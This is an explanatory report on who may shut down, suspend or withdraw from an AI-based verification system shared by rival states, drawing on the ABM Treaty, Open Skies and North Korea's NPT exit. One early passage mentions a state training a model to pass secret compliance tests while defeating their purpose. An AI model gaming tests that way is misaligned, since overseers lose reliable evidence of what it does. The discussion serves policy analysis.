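# Who may stop a verification system shared by rival states: shutdown, suspension and withdrawal

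## What a shared verifier is and what it means to stop one

A shared verifier is a system that rival states jointly accept as a check on whether each is keeping an agreement. Here the term usually means an AI system together with its sensors and data. The idea comes from arms control. States that limited their missiles or nuclear material also agreed on inspectors, cameras and data exchanges, because neither side would take the other's word. Researchers have since proposed similar checks on AI development, and in 2025 the United States government proposed using AI to check compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

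Whoever builds a shared verifier has to decide who may stop it. A state might want to halt the checks because it believes the system is faulty or leaking secrets, because it wants to cheat, or because it wants an unrelated concession from its rival. Whether it can do so depends partly on what the treaty lets a party suspend or leave, on what grounds and with how much notice, and partly on who the system's design makes able to shut it down. As of December 2026, no rival states are known to run a shared AI verifier. The best evidence therefore comes from arms-control treaties and inspections between 1993 and 2026, which relied on human inspectors and so bear on AI only by analogy.

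### An example with two states

Suppose State A and State B agree to cap the amount of computation either may use to train any one AI model. Each has one large data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips. How could B know that A keeps to the cap without A handing over its models and code?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes two kinds of device that would help. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange, so that a checker can compare the job that ran with the one A declared. Analog sensors, such as power meters, give an estimate of how much computing the whole site did. If A's declared jobs account for only 70% of that total, the site also ran something that A did not declare.

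The readings still have to go somewhere that both states trust. In *AI Verification* (2026), Ben Harack, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The hardware in A's data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment for each job, a kind of seal that identifies the data without revealing any of it. Later, A would bring the records themselves to the neutral centre, which would use the seals to check that they are genuine, run the agreed tests in private and release only the result.

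The example adds an AI model, which runs in the neutral centre and reads both states' code, logs and sensor data. Once a month it issues a one-line finding of compliance or breach for each state. Harack's scheme needs only agreed code, but an AI model would be useful where the records are too large or too varied for fixed tests. In this example, the neutral centre is in a third country, State C. The host state is the state on whose territory a site, sensor or computer stands, so A is the host state for A's meters, B for B's meters, and C for the machine that reads them all.

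In Harack's scheme, both sides can inspect every byte of the code, but B may need to keep the content of its tests secret, since A could otherwise train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose. A could therefore be told that it is in breach without being able to see which test it failed. If that happened, A would start to consider shutting the verifier down.

Parts of such a system already exist. Harack reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data that each kept private. The demonstration used confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips already support. But the participants were willing partners, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions against a determined effort by the United States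 or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have not been stress-tested or do not exist yet, and that states could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances.

### What governments have proposed

The United States has come closer than any other government to asking for such a system. On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would take the lead in holding countries to the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new AI system for checking compliance that "everyone can trust". The convention bans germ weapons but has no standing arrangement for checking that its members obey. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that discussion had been largely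 stagnant since 2001, when the United States refused to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". Specialists were less sure, because the same equipment can make medicines and weapons, and some doubt that anyone, with or without AI, can reliably tell the two uses apart.

Little followed from Washington, which issued no fact sheet or working paper, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a writer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. Washington did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The subtitle of the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), mentioned verification, and the questions listed for discussion included "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, spoke there of AI that could help states fill in their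 annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He didn't mention verification until his last paragraph and, as The Trench notes, did not connect it to AI. The convention's working group, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification, had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027.

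The proposal never got far enough to address how the system would be shut down, though one commentary came close. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* asks who would operate and oversee the system, and expects some governments to resist anything that looks like control by one country or company. It recommends that the AI only produce leads for human analysts, never verdicts. Stopping such a tool would do little harm, since the analysts could continue more slowly without it. In the example, however, the verifier's monthly line is itself the check, so stopping the verifier would also stop the checking.

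On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the United States and China, the pair Harack has in mind for an AI treaty, had just held an AI dialogue. Two days later, news outlets reported plans for a more formal "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and for an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's purposes as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He did not list checking each other's compliance.

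The summit produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's published account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government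 has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because an officer's approval of a strike doesn't affect a data centre's power use. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and neither government has announced any verification arrangement.

### Four ways to stop it

"Stopping the verifier" can mean at least four different acts, and the example shows how far apart they are.

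A shutdown is a physical or digital stop to the machine, whether or not the law allows it. For example, a guard in State C could cut the power to the neutral data centre, or an intruder could wreck its software. A shutdown requires only access, and State C has the best access even though the cap does not bind it. A and B both lose their reports at the same moment. The loss may be temporary, because the meters and sealing hardware are in A and B. If they keep running, the machine can work through the backlog once someone turns it back on.

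A can instead cut the machine's inputs by unplugging its own meters or by no longer bringing its records to State C. The machine still runs and keeps reporting on B, so B is visible to a rival it can't observe. B probably won't tolerate that for long. The resulting gap is permanent, because nobody can go back and take a power reading for last March. Inspectors call an unbroken record of what is where "continuity of knowledge", and they may be unable to rebuild it after a gap.

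How much a gap matters depends on breakout time, the time a party needs, once free of checks or limits, to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. Say a forbidden training run takes 100 days on A's chips. A three-day gap in the readings would hide very little of the run, but a 100-day gap could hide all of it. A would then have a finished model, a set of files it could copy and store anywhere, so plugging the meters back in wouldn't help B.

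Missing data is also hard to represent in a report with only two possible words. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Either rule would discourage unplugging, but an honest equipment failure might look like guilt. States can also withhold data from a verifier without openly refusing to cooperate. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that 113 states submitted voluntary annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, and 74 of them kept the reports restricted. An AI system that used only the public reports would miss about two thirds of those submitted.

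Suspending duties is a legal act that temporarily halts some or all obligations while the agreement itself continues. For example, A might announce that it will send no data for the time being. How B should interpret this depends on which duties A has suspended. If A stops the checks but promises to stay under the cap, B loses the evidence from those checks but still has A's promise, and can use satellites and spies to monitor compliance. If A also suspends the cap, there is no longer a limit for B to check.

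Finally, A can withdraw, which means leaving permanently. Withdrawal normally takes effect after a notice period, the time between the announcement and the exit. With only two parties, the agreement then ends for B too. The machine may still be running in State C the next day with years of both states' records in it, so the treaty should specify who erases them.

These acts can come in any combination. A could remain a party for years with its meters unplugged, or it could announce its withdrawal and leave every meter running until the last day of notice. The second is far better for B, even though it ends the treaty, because a notice period gives B useful warning only if it keeps receiving data during that period.

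### What happens to the data centres

So far, A's and B's chips have kept computing whatever happened to the verifier, but that is a design choice. Engineers say that a valve fails open if the flow continues when the control signal is lost, and fails closed if the flow stops. Similarly, when the verifier stops, a fail-open agreement lets the activities it was checking continue unchecked, while a fail-closed agreement requires them to stop too. A treaty can require the activities to stop, or the hardware can enforce this, as with AI chips that stop working when their licence expires.

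Under a fail-open rule, a stop benefits the state that wants to cheat. That state can train unobserved while the verifier is off, and a claimed technical fault that lasts long enough would hide the whole 100-day run. B knows this, so it may start its own forbidden run as soon as the reports stop, in case A has already begun one. Even a real fault could lead B to do this.

Under a fail-closed rule, a state gains much less by stopping the verifier in order to cheat, because the chips it would cheat with stop too, at least if the rule reaches all of them. But anyone who can stop the verifier can now harm everybody who depends on the chips. Suppose A has four times as many chips as B and runs its banks and hospitals on them. If losing the verifier halts both data centres entirely, A loses four times as much computing as B each day. B can then threaten a stop that it could withstand and A could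 not. An intruder with no stake in the treaty could make the same threat.

A narrower rule would idle only the chips of the state that cut its inputs. This would penalize only the state that unplugged its meters, which seems right, but the rule doesn't cover the case where the machine in State C goes down and neither A nor B is at fault. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification mechanism that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve an enforcement action. That could work well with a dozen parties, but if there were only two, A could veto the idling of its own chips, and the agreement would in practice fail open whenever A was under suspicion.

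### The default law

If A and B write no rules on stopping, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies some. Most of its rules on exit give way to any clause the parties have written themselves. China and Russia are parties to the convention. The United States has signed but never ratified it, but treats many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

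Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Arms-control treaties often include a supreme-interests clause, which allows a state to withdraw when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article 57 allows suspension in the same two ways: as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the parties. So if A and B's treaty has no provision for pauses, A needs B's consent to hold back its data for a month, even if A has good reason to think that the machine is leaking.

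Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Twelve months is generous to B when a run takes 100 days, provided that A's meters stay on.

Two further articles give grounds for stopping without the other side's consent. Under Article 60, a material breach by one party to a two-party treaty entitles the other to end it, or to suspend it in whole or in part. A material breach is either a repudiation that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Unplugging the meters would very likely qualify, since B would hardly have accepted the cap without them. It is less clear whether an AI model's report of a breach proves anything, because the convention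 gives such a report no special standing and A could deny it.

When a treaty has more than two parties, the response to a breach is more restricted. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty only between itself and the offender. Under a third rule, which suits arms control, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

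Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. A would probably fail if it argued that the cap no longer serves its purpose because better algorithms now produce dangerous models from computation well under it. Anyone who signs an AI treaty in the 2020s expects algorithms to improve, and that alone is probably enough to defeat the argument. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

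Under Article 65, a party that invokes one of these grounds must notify the others of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement by peaceful means, from negotiation to the courts. In the example, B discovers on day one that A has gone dark, sends its notice, and stays under the cap for about 90 days while A completes nine tenths of a forbidden run. B would surely plead special urgency to avoid this wait, and A would dispute it.

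All these articles deal with treaties, not equipment. They cover switching off the machine or cutting its inputs only as a possible breach, after it has happened. State A can unplug a meter in a minute, but the lawful routes that don't need State B's agreement take three months or a year unless the treaty sets a shorter period.

### Two dangers

One danger is hostage-taking, in which a state threatens to stop the verifier, or to withhold its data or a needed approval, to extract concessions. The threat is strongest where a stop is quick and hurts the other side more, and it can work without being carried out. For example, A could ask for lower tariffs each time its meters come up for maintenance.

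The most obvious defence against hostage-taking is to remove every means of stopping the verifier. The treaty could have no exit clause, guards from both states could keep C's officials out of the machine room, and the chips could be designed not to run without a fresh report. This creates the other danger, a verifier that nobody can stop. If the AI model wrongly reports a breach, or an intruder takes control of it, A and B may both want it off and have no way to do it. The arms-control record is mostly relevant to hostage-taking, because a host state could always send human inspectors home. The only sources on a verifier that nobody can stop are proposals.

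## The ABM Treaty: leaving with six months' notice

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and it left on 13 June 2002. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty in Moscow in 1972. It limited the defences that each superpower could build against the other's long-range missiles, on the theory that a state facing such a defence would build more missiles to get through it. A 1974 protocol limited each side to one defensive site with up to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and dismantled its system there within months.

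The United States withdrew under the treaty's exit clause, and the two sides had no shared inspectors or equipment to argue over. The case therefore shows fairly clearly what an exit clause does by itself.

### Article XV, phrase by phrase

Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) covers withdrawal. It first gives the treaty "unlimited duration", so neither party could simply let the limits expire without having to explain itself. The treaty on nuclear warheads that George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002 was much easier to leave. It was due to expire at the end of 2012, and either side could withdraw before then on three months' notice without giving a reason.

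The supreme-interests clause lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The events don't have to be the other party's actions, so a party can withdraw even if its rival has fully complied with the treaty. They can also be events the parties foresaw, which would not qualify under the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances.

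The words "related to the subject matter" are the only real limit on which grievances count. The events must have something to do with missiles or missile defence. If State A and State B copied this wording into their AI agreement, B's refusal to lower its tariffs would not give A lawful grounds to leave. A could still privately threaten to leave over tariffs, then cite some development in AI when it gave notice.

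Nobody would have the authority to reject that excuse, because the clause depends on what the withdrawing state "decides". The treaty does not define supreme interests and gives no court or third party a say. It set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could discuss suspected violations and changes in the strategic situation, but Article XV does not require a state to take its case there before leaving.

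The state must give the other party six months' notice before it withdraws, and the notice must state the events that it "regards as" having jeopardised its supreme interests. The state again judges this for itself and doesn't have to supply evidence. But a written statement gives rivals, allies and domestic critics specific claims to challenge.

David Ackerman, a lawyer at the US Congress's research service, found in *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002) that many treaties allow withdrawal on notice, but that mostly modern arms-control treaties require extraordinary events and a threat to supreme interests. Most of these also require a statement of reasons, though the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere does not. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea later announced it was leaving, has a similar clause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*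 (2026), Finke cites both treaties as precedents for an AI agreement.

### From notice to exit

The Bush administration wanted to build a national missile defence, which the treaty prohibited, and first tried to leave by agreement with Russia. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* (Arms Control Association) that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the two governments had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together. Putin said that he had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would discuss only a joint exit, which he refused. Article XV did not require his consent, so the United States could still withdraw alone by giving six months' notice.

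The United States sent its notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The text, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, follows the clause closely. In it, the United States said that various states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy missile defences. It didn't accuse Russia of anything, and described its relationship with Russia as cooperative.

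Not everyone agreed that these events were extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. Putin called the American reasons "unconvincing", Boese reports, because neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic ballistic missiles or were likely to get them. Joseph Biden, then a senator, also doubted that the threats Bush cited had put supreme interests in jeopardy. He thought this would make a "nice legal argument" but wasn't sure it could stop the president, and it didn't. Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances, and called the decision mistaken rather than illegal.

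The limits stayed in force during the notice period. In that time, Russia and the United States negotiated the May 2002 treaty, under which each would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The Pentagon also continued to prepare a site at Fort Greely, Alaska, where it planned to install interceptors. As Boese explains in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), the ABM Treaty would have allowed the site if it was strictly for testing, but the Pentagon also said that it could use the interceptors in an emergency. A state can still prepare during a notice period. In the AI example, State A could spend its six months buying chips and assembling training data without exceeding the cap.

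Even so, six months' notice was long given how little the United States could do soon after leaving. Two days after the exit took effect, officials broke ground at Fort Greely for six missile silos, which the Pentagon planned to finish 27 months later, in September 2004. Six silos would fall far short of a defence that could stop a Russian attack. Russia's defence minister called American missile defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. The United States would have needed several years after leaving to build such a defence, so Russia had that time to respond as well as the six months' notice. If A gave the same notice and then began its 100-day training run, B would have about nine months to respond, with data from A's meters for only the first six.

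### Russia's step on START II

Russia did respond on paper. On 14 June, the day after the American exit, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. When the Russian parliament approved START II two years earlier, in April 2000, it attached a list of extraordinary events that would give Russia the right to withdraw. According to the extract in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), one of them was an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

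This is a clever use of a vague clause. A state that alone judges which events are extraordinary can announce its judgement in advance, so that its rival knows the consequences of leaving. The threat didn't deter Washington, but it was weak because START II had never entered into force. Boese describes Russia's step as largely symbolic because the May 2002 treaty had effectively replaced START II. The United States would have had more to lose if Russia had tied the ABM Treaty to an agreement that was restraining Russian missiles.

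### Can a president leave alone?

The ABM Treaty gave each "Party", meaning each state, the right to withdraw, and left open who within the state could exercise it. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but has no rule on who may end one.

Some members of Congress thought Bush had exceeded his authority. The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight* reports that Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a Senate debate on the withdrawal in early June 2002. On 11 June, two days before the withdrawal took effect, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued the president. They argued that he needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. A treaty is part of the law of the land, so in their view a president could not cancel one by himself, just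 as he could not repeal a statute by himself.

They had one encouraging precedent. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued Jimmy Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the trial court ruled in their favour. An appeals court then sided with Carter, partly because the Taiwan treaty had an exit clause that did not mention Congress. The Supreme Court threw out the appeals ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, which courts should leave to the other branches. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early to rule because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

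The ABM suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, which by then had 32 plaintiffs, ended in much the same way. Judge John Bates dismissed it on 30 December 2002, holding that any injury was to Congress as an institution, so individual members could not sue over it, and that ending a treaty was a political question. The Arms Control Association reported that the members decided not to appeal. Ackerman concluded that no court had definitively settled who may end a treaty, though the two cases had made it very hard for individual members of Congress to get a court to intervene.

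The ruling came more than six months after the treaty ended, so a win for the plaintiffs would have come too late to prevent the exit. A rival negotiating with the United States would be unwise to count on Congress or the courts to slow a withdrawal. If A and B want withdrawal to require more than one person's decision, they could write into the treaty that a notice of withdrawal is valid only if the withdrawing state's legislature has approved it.

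### Nothing to switch off

Under Article XII, each party checked the other with its own "national technical means of verification", so no inspectors had to leave and no cameras were switched off when the treaty ended. The phrase covers various kinds of remote monitoring, chiefly reconnaissance satellites, though the article doesn't name them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. The parties could also exchange information through the commission, but only voluntarily.

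The withdrawal ended these promises under the ABM Treaty, but the satellites stayed in orbit. Russia could photograph Fort Greely as well on 14 June 2002 as on 12 June. This arrangement also gave each side little leverage over the other's monitoring. Neither could switch off the other's satellites by giving notice, and attacking one would have been far more serious than leaving a treaty.

Satellites suited this treaty because the things it limited were large, stood outdoors and took years to build. The two countries also still had START, which was signed in 1991, remained in force until December 2009 and had its own extensive verification system, so the end of the ABM Treaty removed only part of what they knew about each other's forces. Relations were also unusually warm. The calm of 2002 is therefore weak evidence that a rival would stay calm if it lost its only view of a dangerous activity.

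### Open Skies, where members shared the pictures

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, worked very differently. It allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over each other's territory. It is one of the closest arms-control parallels to a shared verifier, because the members shared the equipment, the flights and the results.

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets out the rules. Every sensor had to be a type that all members could buy, and cameras could not show detail finer than 30 centimetres. Monitors from the observed country rode on the aircraft. After a flight, the two sides sealed the film together, and the observed country could have its own copy. Any other member could request copies from the country that had made the flight, so a small state with no satellites and few flights of its own could still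 obtain pictures of Russian bases.

The treaty also let the observed country prohibit a single flight that did not comply with its terms, but that country had to send all members a written explanation within seven days. Russia limited flights in other ways. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), a fact sheet with later updates, reports that Russia refused flights over Chechnya and near its border with Georgia, restricted their length over Kaliningrad and imposed altitude limits over Moscow. The Trump administration gave these restrictions as its main reason for leaving the treaty.

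The United States did not have to justify leaving Open Skies, because the treaty has no supreme-interests clause and lets a member leave for any reason on six months' notice. Canada and Hungary, which administer the treaty, must then call a conference of all members within 60 days to consider the effects of the departure. The ABM Treaty did not require a conference, and with only two parties it had little need for one. The American withdrawal from Open Skies took effect on 22 November 2020, according to the list of members in the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. Thirty-three members remained, most of them American allies.

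The United States gave up its flights over Russia and its right to request pictures. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but it could still fly over American bases in Europe because the host countries remained members. Moscow's bigger problem was that America's allies could still fly over Russia. If they passed their pictures to Washington, the United States would keep much of the benefit of membership while its own territory was closed to inspection. According to news reports at the time, Russia demanded that the remaining members promise not to do this.

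Russia's only basis in the treaty for objecting was the rule that members may use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". It could argue that helping a former member was not among those purposes, but neither the article on data nor the one on withdrawal mentions former members. An explicit ban would also have been hard to enforce, because allies could pass photographs to each other unseen.

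In January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave too. Joe Biden could have reversed the American exit after he became president, but in May his administration said that it did not intend to rejoin. Russia's exit took effect on 18 December 2021, so it must have given notice by mid-June. The American exit had made the treaty a worse bargain for the United States' main rival, Russia, which left 13 months later.

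Some states lost more than others. The Moscow Times (2021) quotes two researchers at a peace institute in Hamburg who warned that the American withdrawal would hurt NATO's European members, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites. The United States had its own and could manage without the flights. In a shared system, the state with the best independent sources loses the least by leaving, so its threat to leave is the most credible. States that joined because they couldn't afford their own satellites have the least bargaining power.

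A state that leaves keeps the information it has already received. The withdrawal article of the Open Skies treaty doesn't require a departing member to return its pictures. A former member of an AI verifier would likewise keep its old reports and whatever it had learned about the verifier's blind spots. It would lose its say over how the verifier works, and it would get no new readings unless an ally that stayed passed them on. The remaining members would no longer get readings from the departed state's meters. A treaty could settle in advance whether members may share findings with a state that has left.

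It would be harder to give B a fallback as good as the one Russia had in 2002. Satellites could show B that A was building another data centre, but they could not show what the chips in the existing one were computing.

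## North Korea and the NPT: leaving with one day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea claimed that all but one day of this had already passed in 1993, when it gave notice and then suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. No state had left the NPT before, and the other members never settled whether North Korea had left it lawfully.

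The 1968 NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, known as safeguards, depend on inspectors, seals and cameras inside the country. The host state can therefore stop them, whereas neither side could switch off the satellites the other used to verify the ABM Treaty.

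Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the ABM Treaty's supreme-interests clause. The notice period is half as long. The withdrawing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as every other member and, as under the ABM Treaty, must include its reasons. The article has no provision for suspending a notice.

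### The notice of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), reported that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear technology. North Korea's safeguards agreement was due within 18 months but took effect only in April 1992. By February 1993 inspectors had visited six times, and their evidence suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had reported. The IAEA's board backed the inspectors' request to inspect two more sites. North Korea replied that these were military sites and that the United States had fabricated the intelligence about them.

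On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) lists North Korea's two reasons: Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the inspectors' alleged bias. North Korea did not offer to allow any inspections under the treaty during the notice period, though it did let inspectors service their cameras in May.

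The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that most of the Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but that China opposed this. The Council therefore only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, and North Korea refused.

American and North Korean officials began meeting in New York on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal was due to take effect, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993). On 11 June they issued a joint statement, which the peace-agreements database PA-X reproduces. The two governments agreed on principles that included assurances against the threat and use of force. North Korea had decided "unilaterally to suspend" its withdrawal and would decide for itself how long the suspension lasted. The statement came 91 days into the 92-day notice period,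 which ran from 12 March to 12 June.

### What North Korea got for pausing

For the next 16 months North Korea claimed to be neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It set out this "unique status" in a memorandum its UN ambassador sent to the Security Council (Pak, 1994, *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*). The memorandum describes the safeguards agreement as having been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993. North Korea would accept only the inspections needed for continuity of knowledge, such as changing camera tapes and checking seals, and even those would depend on progress in its talks with the United States.

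In March 1994 inspectors asked to swab the glove boxes at the plant where North Korea could separate plutonium. North Korea refused because the swabs bore on the old dispute about how much plutonium it had already made. It was willing to let the cameras record future activity, but not to let inspectors investigate the past. The IAEA said it could not verify that the plant had been idle, and its board found North Korea in further breach of the safeguards agreement.

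The United States may have been more accommodating than the board. The memorandum quotes Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat, as saying in December 1993 that his government understood North Korea's unique status and wanted the country to meet technical requirements for continuity, "not the Agency's legal requirements". This is North Korea's own account of a private meeting, so it may be selective.

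The dispute became more dangerous in June 1994. North Korea left the IAEA, though this didn't end its safeguards agreement, and the United States prepared for a possible attack on the reactor and the separation plant. Former president Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, and reported that Kim was ready to negotiate. This visit came a year after North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal, although Bunn dates it to 1993 in both articles and credits it with the suspension.

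The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994, summarised in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003). North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, and to remain in the NPT. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two light-water reactors for generating electricity, and steps towards normal relations. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was finished.

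How much of this North Korea gained by giving notice is unclear. The United States also wanted to stop the plutonium programme and avoid a war, and might have offered a similar deal even if North Korea had never threatened to leave. But the notice gave the talks of June 1993 a deadline, and North Korea obtained a public assurance against attack without readmitting inspectors on the IAEA's terms. It could also use the threat again, since by its own count it could now leave at one day's notice. The United States benefited too, because the 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme for about eight years.

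In the AI example, State A could likewise give three months' notice, bargain until the last day and then pause the notice. From then on, State B would get one day's warning of an exit, and A could ask for concessions whenever it considered restarting the notice.

### The shutdown before the withdrawal

The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, but North Korea later denied making the admission. The oil shipments stopped. The reactors, due in 2003, were also far behind schedule, and KCNA complained in its report that the project had got no further than preparing the site.

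On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart its frozen facilities. It had also asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise remove them itself. According to the IAEA (2002), its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied the same day, urging North Korea not to act alone and proposing a meeting of technical experts. On 21 December North Korea started cutting the seals. The IAEA reported that by 24 December North Korea had disrupted monitoring at three facilities, including a pond that held some 8,000 spent fuel rods, and that officials had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while inspectors watched. The inspectors saved the tapes from 15 cameras and left the country on 31 December.

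North Korea announced its withdrawal ten days later. By then, even a full three months' notice would have given the other members no readings from inside the facilities. Senator Joseph Biden told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the rods could yield four or five more weapons within months. The notice period in Article X was therefore about as long as the breakout time, and would have been useful mainly if the cameras had kept running.

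In January 2003, North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT and said the safeguards agreement no longer bound it (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). In the same statement, it said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. It was still bargaining. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) noted that North Korea might reverse its decision if the United States resumed the oil supplies.

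### Could the old notice resume?

North Korea's argument rests on the word "suspend". It had never revoked its notice, and the United States had agreed to a joint statement that let North Korea alone decide how long the suspension lasted. Other governments could see that North Korea could still leave the treaty. On the day of the joint statement, President Clinton welcomed North Korea's agreement "to suspend its withdrawal" (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks with North Korea*, 1993). Britain, which keeps the treaty's official records along with the United States and Russia, also described the notice as suspended. In 1994 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that his government was urging North Korea to affirm its "permanent commitment" to the treaty (UK Parliament, *North Korea*).

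But they had not agreed that the days from 1993 would count. Article X requires notice "three months in advance", which Bunn and Timerbaev say is meant to give the Security Council time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response. The days that passed in 1993 gave nobody time to do this in 2003. The treaty had also grown from 153 members to 188 between the two dates, so dozens of members would never have received the first notice. And North Korea had promised in 1994 to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a notice that still had one day to run.

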